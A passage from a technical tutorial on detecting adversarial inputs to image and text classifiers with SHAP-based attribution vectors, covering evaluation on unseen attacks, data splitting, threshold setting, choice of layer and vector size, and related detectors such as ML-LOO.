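The detector is itself a neural network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 ReLU units and a single output p between 0 and 1. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

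−[ t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p) ]

where t is the label, so a confident wrong answer costs the most. For CIFAR-10 this network has 199,073 adjustable parameters. After a fifth of the training vectors go to validation, about 23,700 remain to fit them, so the network could easily memorise its training set. To prevent this, Fidel and colleagues stopped training once the loss on the validation vectors had not improved for 20 passes through the data, with a maximum of 500 passes.

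The AUC figures pool all the attacks. Fidel and colleagues also plotted the true positive rate for each attack at a false positive rate of 0.05. They described this rate as high for most attacks, so some were evidently harder to detect.

The clean test inputs were probably easier than those a deployed detector would receive. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, but Fidel and colleagues used 9,339 clean inputs, so they apparently kept only the images that the classifier labelled correctly. The other 661 may have unusual attribution vectors. If a detector flagged half of them and 5% of the images that were kept, its false positive rate on all 10,000 would be about 8%.

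The clean training inputs pose a similar problem because they came from the classifier's own training data. A network usually fits those images more closely than new ones, so their attribution vectors may look more typical of their class than those of new clean images. A detector trained on them could give new clean images scores that are too high. It is safer to train the detector on clean labelled images held back from the classifier's training, although this leaves the classifier with a slightly smaller training set.

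### Leaving one attack out

To test the detector on unseen attacks, Fidel and colleagues grouped the adversarial inputs by attack method and distance measure, so that PGD under the L∞ distance and PGD under the L2 distance formed separate groups. For each group, they trained a new detector on all the others and tested it on the omitted group, with an equal number of clean inputs. The AUC hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and rose by 0.006 on MNIST. The rise is probably not a real improvement, since removing an attack from training is unlikely to make it easier to detect. The two MNIST figures also come from differently composed test sets, and the one for unseen attacks comes from many separately trained detectors.

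This test shows that the detector doesn't need examples of the exact combination of method and distance that it faces. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, because attacks similar to the omitted one can stay in training. When PGD under L∞ is omitted, the detector may still learn from BIM under L∞ and PGD under L2. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), whose guidelines Fidel and colleagues say they generally followed, advises testers to combine either BIM or PGD with a different kind of attack rather than pair them, because the two are nearly identical.

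Experiments with detectors that don't use SHAP values show that success on attacks similar to the training attack doesn't guarantee success on others. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) trained several detectors on a single-step gradient attack. One of them also detected BIM and a variant of PGD but failed on the other attacks. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. On TIPIM, which produces a different kind of perturbation, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed attacks and false alarms) was 84.39%.

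It is not always obvious which attacks are similar enough that training on one helps detect another. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) reports that a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner inputs had an accuracy of 0.961 on PGD but 0.553 on FGSM, although both attacks follow the sign of the gradient. An older detector in the same comparison scored 0.971 on FGSM and 0.695 on JSMA, an attack that changes only a few input values. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports an average AUC above 98% on unseen attacks, but when its detector was trained on EAD, its performance on AutoAttack fell below 50%. Averages hide such failures, so a builder should look at the worst result for any omitted attack as well as the mean.

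A stricter test omits a whole family of attacks from training. FGSM, BIM and PGD would form one family, whichever distance measure they use, and Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and attacks that only query the classifier's outputs would form others. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains on white-box attacks, which use the classifier's weights, and tests on black-box attacks, which do not, then swaps the two groups. The omitted family should also be absent from the validation data, because otherwise it influences when training stops. Fidel and colleagues met this condition because they took their validation vectors from the training set. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which covers attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions, applies the same rule to whole attack families.

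Attackers can also try more than one method on the same input. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as defended only if every attack on it fails. Suppose five attacks each fool the classifier and evade the detector on 5% of inputs. An attacker who tries all five succeeds on 5% of inputs if the attacks all work on the same inputs, and on 25% if no two work on the same input. Finding the true figure requires running every attack on the same inputs, which random sampling doesn't do.

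### Missing comparisons

Fidel and colleagues did not train a detector on the raw penultimate activations, so their results can't show whether the SHAP values helped. There is good reason to ask. If the explained outputs are logits, each SHAP value has the closed form W_jk(hⱼ − μⱼ). A unit in the detector's first layer, with a weight u_jk for each SHAP value, computes

Σⱼₖ u_jk W_jk (hⱼ − μⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ + constant, where aⱼ = Σₖ u_jk W_jk

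The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the 64 activations. A detector that receives only those activations could therefore compute the same function, and its first layer would need about a tenth as many parameters. The SHAP values might make training easier, however. If the explained outputs are probabilities, the SHAP values also contain a nonlinear transformation that the activation-only detector would have to learn. Measuring either benefit would require an experiment that compares the two detectors using the same inputs and training procedure.

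Fidel and colleagues compared their detector with results from other papers. They quote an average accuracy of 0.87 for a detector that uses internal-layer activations, tested on the same attack it was trained on. Another detector they quote, which measures how the logits respond to random noise, caught 99.1% of PGD inputs under L∞ at a false positive rate of 0.2%. The papers used different classifiers and attacks, so these numbers don't show which method is better.

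They left testing against attackers who know about the detector to future work. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attackers "of very limited utility".

### The same procedure on text

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to text classifiers in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*. Gradient-sign attacks do not carry over directly to text, because one cannot add a small ε to a word. Huber and colleagues used PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. It ranks each word by how much the classifier's probabilities change when the word is replaced with its best synonym and when it is replaced with an unknown-word marker. It then substitutes synonyms one at a time until the label changes.

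The protected classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Because the attack changes individual words, Huber and colleagues computed SHAP values for the input words instead of the penultimate layer. The network receives each word as a list of numbers (its embedding), and SHAP values are additive, so a word's SHAP value is the sum of the values for those numbers. The detector takes a fixed-length vector, so they cut or padded each text to 100 tokens and used one SHAP value per token per class. This gives 200 numbers for a film review from the IMDb dataset, which has two classes, and 400 for an article from AG News, which has four topics.

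Some of this vector is redundant. In the examples that Huber and colleagues show, the SHAP values explain class probabilities. The two probabilities always sum to 1, so a word that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The exact SHAP values for the second class are therefore those for the first with the signs reversed, and 100 of the 200 numbers would carry the same information.

They made one adversarial copy of each text, trained the detector on 80% of the vectors and tested it on the rest. The table gives the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial).

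| Dataset | Vectors | Neural network | Random forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| IMDb | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Yelp Polarity | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The random forest combines many decision trees, and the support vector machine (SVM) draws a curved boundary between the two kinds of vector. The neural network was clearly better than both on IMDb and Yelp Polarity, and the three performed about equally on the other two datasets. The Yelp result is imprecise because it is based on only 188 vectors (a fifth of 940), so the accuracy of 0.94 has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Huber and colleagues also trained detectors on subsets of up to 10,000 vectors, apparently from AG News. F1 levelled off at about 4,000 vectors for the neural network and 3,000 for the random forest, so the detectors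 for the three smaller datasets might have improved with more data.

A linear SVM, which can only draw a flat boundary, reached 0.67 on AG News. This fits the idea that an attack makes contributions conflict. Suppose each attribution vector has two numbers, and clean inputs give (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for the other, while adversarial inputs give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear score a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c averages to c over the clean pair and also over the adversarial pair, so it can't be negative for both clean vectors and positive for both adversarial ones. Two ReLU units can separate them, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 0 for the clean vectors and 2 for the adversarial ones. The SVM result is a good reason not to start with a linear detector, though it doesn't prove that real attribution vectors follow this pattern.

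Adding the predicted class to the vector made no difference on AG News. This was expected, because SHAP values are additive, so a vector covering every class already determines the prediction.

The detectors did not transfer well between datasets. One trained on SST-2 had an F1 of 0.42 on IMDb, and one trained on IMDb had an F1 of 0.56 on SST-2. The detector trained on Yelp Polarity did better, with 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. Huber and colleagues call these results promising, but a detector that flags every input in a balanced test set has an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its true positive rate is 1. If their scores are averages over clean and adversarial texts, random guessing gives about 0.5, still above 0.42.

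Huber and colleagues used only PWWS, so they could not test their detector on unseen attacks. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) did so in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, using a related detector that replaces SHAP values with a simpler score. To score a word, they remove it and subtract the highest other logit from the logit of the class predicted before the removal. In their example, a negative review contains the word "worst", and removing it gives a score of 3.43, so the classifier still predicts "negative". An attack replaces "worst" with "tough" and makes one other substitution, which changes the prediction to "positive". Removing "tough" then gives a score of −3.64, so the prediction returns to "negative".

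They sort these scores before passing them to the detector, so each position in the vector represents a rank. In Huber and colleagues' vectors, each position represents a place in the text, so the same suspicious word affects the vector differently at the start of a review than at the end. Someone building a detector could sort SHAP values the same way.

This detector was trained on PWWS attacks against an IMDb classifier. Its F1 was 92.1% on PWWS, 94.2% on TextFooler, 88.5% on IGA and 88.0% on BAE. All four attacks replace words, so this again tests the detector on attacks similar to the one it was trained on. On short film reviews, its F1 fell to 74.1%, even for PWWS. Mosca and colleagues suggest that a short clean text may depend on a few very influential words, as an attacked text does. This could also explain the low scores of the SHAP detectors on SST-2, a set of single sentences.

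Mosca and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier as the detector, with F1 scores ranging only from 90.4% to 92.4%. They also repeated their main tests over 30 random splits of the training data. The 95% confidence interval for F1 was ±0.5 points on the original task but up to ±5.5 points on others, a variation that a single split would not have shown.

### Splitting the data

It is safest to divide the original inputs into separate groups for training, validation, threshold setting and testing before attacking them, so that each clean input and all its adversarial copies stay in the same group. The two text studies mixed clean and adversarial vectors before splitting, and neither mentions keeping pairs together. With a random 80/20 split, about four in five test vectors would have their counterpart in the training set.

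This could bias the results in either direction. A detector that memorises its training data would do worse if a test vector's counterpart in the training set is similar but has the opposite label. It would do better if one photograph yields several adversarial inputs, with some in the training set and others in the test set. In either case, the test no longer measures performance on new inputs. The CIFAR-10 detector seems to avoid the problem in its final test, because its clean test inputs match the standard test set. But Fidel and colleagues chose their validation vectors at random, so versions of the same photograph could be in both the training and validation sets, which could delay the point at which training stops.

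The builder also has to decide which inputs count as clean. Carlini and colleagues point out that some applications can reject noisy inputs, while others must classify them correctly. If the application must classify them, the clean examples should include inputs with random noise about as large as the adversarial perturbations, or the detector may learn to flag any disturbance. Failed attacks, which leave the predicted label unchanged, are best left out of training and reported separately.

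### Class balance and the threshold

Training on roughly equal numbers of clean and adversarial vectors gives the detector enough examples of both. However, a detector trained with cross-entropy estimates the probability of an attack for the mix in its training set, not for the inputs it receives in use, so a threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning. To convert the output, the builder multiplies its odds by the ratio of the real odds of an attack to the odds in training. After balanced training, for example, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial in use, the converted odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of under 1%.

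Mosca and colleagues show how the rates change as the threshold falls. The last column of this table applies those rates to a stream in which 1 text in 100 is adversarial.

| Threshold | Adversarial texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Correct flags at 1 attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 97.6% | 14.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 17.7% | 5.3% |

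They report that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 lowers precision and F1 by less than two percentage points. However, their precision figures match an average over both classes. For the texts flagged as adversarial, precision on the balanced test set falls from about 90% to 85%. In a stream of 10,000 texts that includes 100 attacks, the lower threshold would catch about three more attacks and raise about 710 more false alarms.

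A detector can also miss attacks because its threshold is far too high. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), a detector trained on FGSM scored weak PGD inputs higher than clean ones, but nearly all of their scores were below the threshold of 0.5, so it classified them as clean. A threshold of 0.001 would have made it over 99% accurate. Using the PGD scores to choose that threshold would make the test unfair, because PGD is supposed to be an unseen attack.

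A builder can set the threshold without any adversarial inputs. They can score 1,000 clean inputs not used in training or validation, then place the threshold so that exactly 50 of the scores exceed it. This gives an estimated false positive rate of 0.05, and sampling error puts the true rate between about 0.036 and 0.064. The 1,000 inputs should include any that the classifier gets wrong, because the detector will receive such inputs in use. A much lower rate needs many more inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.001, only one of the 1,000 scores would exceed the threshold, and even with 10,000 inputs the estimate would depend on just ten.

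## Choosing which layer to explain and how many numbers to keep

A detector can use SHAP values for the pixels, for the units of one internal layer, or for the units of many layers. This choice determines the length of the attribution vector, which affects how many training examples the detector needs and how much computation each input takes. It also affects how much evidence of an attack the vector contains, because attacks don't disturb every layer equally.

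### The size of the vector

The vector has one number for each pairing of a unit in the explained layer with an explained class. ResNet-56, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Fidel and colleagues attacked, has 64 neurons in its penultimate layer, so explaining all ten classes gives 64 × 10 = 640 numbers. The table compares this with other choices for the standard ResNet-56 design. The last column gives the number of weights between the vector and a first hidden layer of 256 units, the size Fidel and colleagues used.

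| Explained layer | Numbers per class | Ten classes | First-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 30,720 | 7.9 million |
| One block output, middle stage | 8,192 | 81,920 | 21 million |
| Penultimate | 64 | 640 | 0.16 million |
| All 27 block outputs | 258,048 | 2,580,480 | 661 million |
| All 27 block outputs, summed by channel | 1,008 | 10,080 | 2.6 million |

A block is a group of layers with a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. Part of the signal therefore bypasses the layers inside the block, so the SHAP values at those layers may not sum to the change in the classifier's output. The whole signal passes through each block's output, which consists of 16, 32 or 64 channels, each a grid of activations from one filter. Because SHAP values are additive, summing them within each channel keeps the correct total but loses their positions in the image.

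Larger images and more classes make the problem much worse. Inception-V3, the ImageNet network in Saito and Wang's experiments, takes an input of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Attributions for all of them across 1,000 classes would take up more than a gigabyte per image at four bytes per number. Explaining the 2,048 penultimate neurons instead gives 2,048 × 1,000 = 2,048,000 numbers per image, so 30,000 training vectors would take up about 246 gigabytes. Keeping only the attributions for the predicted class leaves 2,048 numbers per image, or about 246 megabytes in total.

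*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) describes the same problem in a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. A 720 × 480 image has 345,600 pixels (the paper gives 355,200), so the detector uses SHAP values for the 1,000 units of a pooling layer rather than for each pixel.

Choosing a smaller layer may save little computation, because the number of backward passes in DeepExplainer depends on the number of references and explained outputs, not on the number of units. With 100 references, explaining one class takes 100 backward passes per image and explaining 1,000 classes takes 100,000, at any layer that requires backward passes. The penultimate layer offers the large saving because the closed form for logits requires none. Explaining many layers takes a lot of computation mainly because DeepExplainer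 handles one layer per run. A single backward pass already computes the multipliers for every layer it crosses, so writing code to save them can avoid most of the repetition.

### Length and overfitting

A linear detector with d inputs can fit any labelling of d + 1 vectors, unless the vectors line up in a special way. The CIFAR-10 experiment left about 23,700 vectors for training. If each had contained the 30,720 values of the input layer, a linear detector could have fit even random labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy would not show that the detector works on new inputs. With 640 values per vector, a linear detector can fit every possible labelling of at most 641 vectors.

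Useless numbers also make a detector less accurate by adding noise. Suppose that clean and adversarial vectors differ on average by three standard deviations along one direction, and that every other direction is pure noise. A simple detector averages 1,000 training vectors of each kind and scores a new input along the line between the two averages. If that line matched the true direction exactly, the detector would classify 93% of inputs correctly. Each extra number adds estimation error, so accuracy would fall to about 92% with 640 numbers, 70% with 30,720 and 58% with 268,203. Real detectors reduce this loss by using regularisation, which penalises large weights, or by stopping training early, but they still need more examples as the vector grows.

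The number of training examples needed for each number in the vector varies. The text detectors of Huber and colleagues apparently stopped improving at roughly eight to ten training vectors per number. A builder can find where another detector stops improving by training it on a quarter, half and all of the data. If the validation result is still rising with all the data, the longer vector needs more examples before anyone can judge it fairly.

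### Why 640 numbers contain only 64

When SHAP explains the logits using the penultimate layer, neuron j's value for class k is W_jk(hⱼ − μⱼ). Each neuron's ten values are therefore ten fixed weights multiplied by the same varying number, so the whole vector has only 64 degrees of freedom, one per neuron. In the earlier example with two neurons and two classes, the clean input gives (4, −2, 1, −1) and the perturbed one gives (1, −0.5, −1, 1). The second number is always minus half the first, and the fourth is always minus the third, so two of the four numbers determine the rest.

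Linear detectors on the 640 values and on the 64 activations are therefore equally expressive, provided that every neuron has a nonzero weight for at least one class. The builder can also use the limit of 64 to check stored vectors quickly, because a matrix with these vectors as its rows should have a rank of at most 64. If the rank is higher and rounding error isn't the cause, the explained output isn't a logit or the explained layer isn't the penultimate one.

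The SHAP values may still make training easier, because they rescale the activations. Suppose the builder penalises the sum of the squared detector weights. Working through the algebra, a linear detector on the 640 values behaves exactly like one on the activations after multiplying neuron j by

√(W_j1² + W_j2² + … + W_j10²)

which is the length of its list of outgoing weights. If this length is 2 for one neuron and 0.1 for another, a given response to the same change in activation costs the detector 400 times less in penalty for the first neuron. This helps if attacks act mostly through neurons with large outgoing weights, and hurts if the useful signs are elsewhere.

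Many builders would remove this effect without noticing, because it is common to standardise a detector's inputs by subtracting each number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standard deviation of a SHAP value contains the factor |W_jk|, so the division cancels the weight's magnitude and leaves only its sign. Each neuron's ten SHAP values become ten copies of its standardised activation, some with the sign reversed. A builder can keep the scaling by dividing the whole vector by one constant instead.

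Explaining only the predicted class, by contrast, makes the weights depend on the classifier's decision. For example, two neurons might have weights (1, 1) for class A and (−1, −1) for class B, with equal baseline logits.

| Input | Activations minus background means | Predicted class | SHAP values for that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | A | (1, 1) |
| Clean | (−1, −1) | B | (1, 1) |
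| Adversarial | (1.5, −1) | A | (1.5, −1) |
| Adversarial | (−1.5, 1) | B | (1.5, −1) |

No linear detector on the activations can separate these inputs, since the clean pair and the adversarial pair have the same average. With the SHAP values, the detector only needs to check whether the second number is negative. A small neural network could learn the same rule from the activations, but it would have to learn how each neuron affects each class's score. This example is probably the best argument for using attributions at the penultimate layer, and the detector uses 64 numbers rather than 640.

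The SHAP detector needs to be compared with a control detector trained and tuned in the same way on the same layer's activations. When the SHAP vector covers only the predicted class, the control should also receive that class as an input. A second control can use just the ten logits. Each class's SHAP values sum to its logit minus a baseline, so the SHAP detector might learn little more than how confident the classifier is. If the SHAP detector doesn't beat both controls, the builder can drop the explainer and its background set. Activations have worked as detector inputs before. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector that turns final-layer activations into binary codes and classifies them with a support vector machine.

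### Where attacks show inside the network

Several experiments suggest that attacks have their clearest effect in the last layers. A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, tested ResNet-152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When an attack changed the predicted class, the representations in the early and middle layers still largely matched the original class. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that if one predicts a class from every layer, the probability of the attack's target class rises only in the very last layers. Attacks designed to change the class predicted from a middle layer also had little effect on the classes predicted from early or late layers.

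*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) describes a more gradual change. It classifies inputs at each layer by their nearest neighbours, and accuracy on adversarial inputs falls with depth as they move away from their correct class.

*Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (2022) uses such disagreement between layers to detect adversarial inputs. It attaches a small classifier to every layer before the last and records the class each one predicts. It also counts how many of these predictions match the target class (presumably the network's final answer, since the true label is unknown in use) and how often the prediction changes from one layer to the next. For a network with 12 layers, this part of the vector has only 13 numbers.

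*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that clean and adversarial inputs produce substantially different activation distributions at all levels, starting in the early layers. Retraining only the early layers on adversarial inputs made networks much less susceptible to attack, while retraining only the late layers did not make them robust.

These results are compatible, because a layer's activations can still resemble a car's in some ways while differing from those of any clean car. Suppose a middle layer has two units. Unit 1 is near 1 for cars and −1 for cats. Unit 2 is near 0 for all clean images, and increasing it by 1 adds 20 to the "cat" logit. An attack moves a car from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). A classifier that uses only unit 1 would still output "car", but the small change in unit 2 has raised the network's "cat" logit by 2. In any network where the whole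 signal passes through the middle layer, an attack can't change the label without changing that layer's activations, because the later layers receive no other input.

SHAP values may be more useful at middle layers than at the penultimate layer. In the example, the activation of unit 2 changes by only 0.1, but its SHAP value for "cat" changes by 2 because the SHAP value also depends on how the later layers process that activation. No simple formula converts a unit's activation into its SHAP value at these layers, since the unit's effect usually depends on the other units. An activation detector might still find the change if its inputs are standardised, because unit 2 hardly varies among clean images. The builder therefore needs an activation control at middle layers too.

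Which layer shows an attack also depends on the attack. Yun and colleagues start from the assumption that an adversarial perturbation causes a disproportionate jump at only a few layers. To find jumps at internal layers, they train small networks to reconstruct each layer's activations from the last internal layer's, and look for large, uneven errors. A separate test of the logits measures how much the prediction changes under slight transformations of the image, relative to the change in the internal layers. Neither test uses SHAP values. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, they obtained these AUCs:

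| Attack | Internal-layer test | Logit test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.9993 | 0.9750 | 0.9985 |
| PGD | 0.9689 | 0.9861 | 0.9937 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9999 | 0.9708 | 0.9991 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9999 | 0.9960 | 0.9999 |
| Square Attack | 0.8538 | 0.9747 | 0.9595 |

Reconstruction errors for FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack had sharp peaks at particular layers, while those for PGD and Square Attack (which needs no gradients) were nearly as smooth as for clean inputs. Yun and colleagues conclude that PGD and Square Attack mainly affect the logits. The FGSM and PGD results aren't directly comparable, though, because FGSM had a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 and PGD only 0.02. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, the internal-layer test instead detected PGD better than FGSM, with AUCs of 0.9999 and 0.9431 respectively. The best layer for one network therefore doesn't reliably predict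 the best layer for another.

You can get a first impression of which layer to explain without computing any SHAP values. Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, give a method for plotting how far different attacks move the representations of CIFAR-10 images across a selected set of layers. Large movements don't guarantee good detection, because clean images also differ from one another. A good candidate is a layer where the attack moves an image much further than this ordinary variation.

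### One layer, several layers or all of them

In *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, Lin and Yu (2023) computed SHAP values for the neurons in each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained detectors on the values from a single layer, several layers or all layers. Detection accuracy improved as they included more layers.

They also replaced the SHAP values with a bitmap. For each input, they used the values to select the critical neurons, then marked those 1 and the rest 0. If a layer has SHAP values of 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05 and the two largest count as critical, its bitmap is 1010. The detector was more accurate with the bitmap than with SHAP values from one or several layers, and about as accurate as with values from all layers. It also took much less computation to train and run.

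One possible reason a vector can improve after losing most of its detail is that a ranking ignores overall scale. If every SHAP value doubles because the classifier is more confident, the same two values are still the largest. A bitmap also takes up much less space. One bit for each of the 258,048 activations in ResNet-56's block outputs comes to 32 kilobytes, while the SHAP values for one class take about a megabyte. But the builder still has to compute the SHAP values to find the critical neurons, so using a bitmap doesn't reduce the computation in the attribution step.

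Lin (2023), in a master's thesis with the same title, extended the method to three datasets and added two detectors that need less computation. Both use a decision graph, which pools the critical neurons of many inputs to identify the neurons that generally matter for the classification. One detector uses the graph to choose the best single layer and takes only that layer's SHAP values. The other, called activation status, takes the activations of the neurons in the graph, so once the graph is built it should need only a forward pass for each new input. Lin found that both detected attacks adequately with little computation, and that all the proposed detectors also worked on attacks missing from their training data.

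The activation-status detector is close to the control that the CIFAR-10 study by Fidel and colleagues lacks. Its success suggests that SHAP values may be more useful for choosing neurons once, in advance, than for describing every input. The control is incomplete, because a random set of neurons, or the most active ones, might have worked as well. The advantage of using all layers is similarly ambiguous, since activations from all layers might improve on those from one layer by just as much. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are, so the builder has to measure whether another few layers are worth the extra computation. *Neural Computing and Applications* accepted an article on the method, *Effective Adversarial Example Detection with DeepSHAP Summary*, in 2025.

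### Keeping fewer classes, neurons or directions

The easiest reduction is to explain only the predicted class, which is almost unavoidable with 1,000 classes. A useful variant subtracts the values for the second-highest class, so each number measures a neuron's contribution to the margin between the two. In the earlier example, the clean input's margin of A over B splits into (6, 2), and the perturbed input's margin of B over A splits into (−1.5, 2). The subtraction removes anything that raises both logits equally. It also keeps some information about the original class when that class ranks second, which is likely if the attack stopped as soon as the label changed.

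Keeping only the top k neurons makes sense if the network's performance depends mostly on a few of them. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the filters of Inception-V3, treating the network's performance as the payoff. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet. They also used the method to find filters that are vulnerable to attacks. The detector in *MeetSafe* (Stenhuis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses critical hidden features instead of the entire feature space, partly because deep networks produce so many features.

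The right k probably depends on how the classifier was trained. *Understanding adversarial robustness of deep neural networks* reports that vulnerable models rely mostly on a small subset of neurons, whereas robust models rely on a wider set. A k that suits an ordinary classifier could therefore discard too much after the classifier is retrained on adversarial inputs.

The builder can pick the k neurons once for all inputs or separately for each input. With a fixed set, each position in the vector always refers to the same neuron. Picking them separately finds the neurons that matter for each input, but the detector then also needs their indices, unless it uses only the sorted values. Either way, the neurons that matter most for correct classification may not be the ones that best reveal an attack. The builder could instead choose the neurons whose values differ most between clean and adversarial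 inputs, but must use only the training set to choose them. If the validation inputs influence the choice, the validation result will be too optimistic.

A projection replaces the vector with a smaller number of weighted sums. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the sums that vary most across the data. At the penultimate layer, it can compress 640 logit-based values into 64 without loss, but the 64 activations already contain the same information. Compressing further may discard the signal needed for detection, because the largest variation usually comes from differences between classes rather than the attack. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and the same distribution for clean and adversarial inputs, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that differs by 2 between them. PCA with one component would keep the first direction and discard the second,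 which is the one that helps detect the attack.

For the input layer, a natural alternative is to sum the SHAP values within patches of the image. Dividing a 299 × 299 image into a 13 × 13 grid of patches, each 23 × 23 pixels, reduces 268,203 SHAP values to 169. In the earlier linear example, the attack slightly raised every SHAP value. With the same average increase, the sum of the 1,587 values in a patch rises by about 0.5. If the clean values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.0025, their sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Summing therefore increases the attack's effect from about an eighth of a standard deviation to about five. The real improvement could be far smaller, because neighbouring pixels aren't independent and deep networks aren't linear.

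### Reducing each explanation to its spread

The most drastic reduction keeps one number that measures how much the attributions vary. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, built a detector this way with leave-one-out attributions, which are simpler than SHAP values. They set input feature i to zero and record the drop in the predicted class's probability:

φᵢ = f_c(x) − f_c(x with feature i set to 0)

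A feature's leave-one-out value is its marginal contribution when it is added after all the others. For the score f = 2x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to 0, the leave-one-out values are 3, 2 and 1, while the Shapley values are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The Shapley values sum to the output, 3, but the leave-one-out values sum to 6. A measure of spread can still use leave-one-out values because it does not need them to sum to the output.

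Yang and colleagues noticed that attributions were more widely spread for adversarial images than for clean ones. They tried measuring the spread with the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation and the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. All three worked, and they chose the interquartile range because it was slightly better and less sensitive to extreme values. They made this comparison using the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tends to leave an image just across the decision boundary.

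Saturation probably explains part of the difference. With two classes, the probability p changes with the logit gap at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Hiding a pixel can therefore have about 250 times as much effect on p when the classifier is undecided as when it is confident. If so, the spread partly measures low confidence and should fail on adversarial inputs that the classifier labels confidently. Yang and colleagues found that the output-layer spread failed when the attacks had mixed confidence levels.

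They solved this by using more layers, hence the name ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out). For each masked image, they also recorded the change in selected neurons of the intermediate layers. They then calculated the spread of these changes for each neuron and trained a logistic regression on the spreads. The masked images pass through those layers anyway, so this needs no extra runs of the classifier. For each attack, they trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and the corresponding clean ones, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs. The table shows results for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

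| Training attack | Test attack | AUC | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| PGD | PGD | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | 0.992 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 0.879 | 0.48 |
| Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | 0.796 | 0.14 |
| PGD, mixed limits | PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.98 |
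| PGD, mixed limits | PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.767 | 0.23 |

The first three rows show that a short vector can work very well when the training and test attacks match. Training on Carlini-Wagner also let the detector recognise DeepFool, but not FGSM, so Yang and colleagues' claim that it could recognise unknown attacks is only partly true. The detector caught 14% of FGSM inputs, while two older detectors caught 17% and 22% at the same false positive rate. Shortening the vector limits overfitting to individual training images, but it doesn't stop the detector from depending on one kind of attack.

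Using more layers made the detector harder to evade. Yang and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of its design and parameters. The attack changed the label and avoided detection on 93% of images when the detector used only the standard deviation at the output. Its success rate against the multi-layer version fell to 52% with standard deviations and 36% with interquartile ranges. The 36% may underestimate how often the detector can be evaded, because the interquartile range isn't differentiable and the attack had to approximate it with the standard deviation.

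The main drawback of ML-LOO is the number of times it runs the classifier. Masking each value of a CIFAR-10 image separately takes 3,072 runs, and an Inception-V3 input would take 268,203. Yang and colleagues suggest masking only a sample of the pixels. A builder could also apply the same statistics to SHAP values, which DeepExplainer computes with far fewer passes, but an attack may not increase their spread. In the two-neuron example, the logit-based values for the predicted class are (4, 1) for the clean input and (−0.5, 1) for the perturbed one, so the attack halves the gap between the two values. The detector should therefore learn from training data whether attacks raise or lower the spread.

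### Selecting a vector with validation data

Results from other networks can suggest candidates, but the builder has to choose between them on the protected classifier itself. A reasonable procedure starts with the cheapest vectors:

1. Set aside the test inputs, and divide the remaining originals into training and validation groups before attacking them.
2. Train the controls: one detector on the penultimate activations plus the predicted class, and one on the logits.
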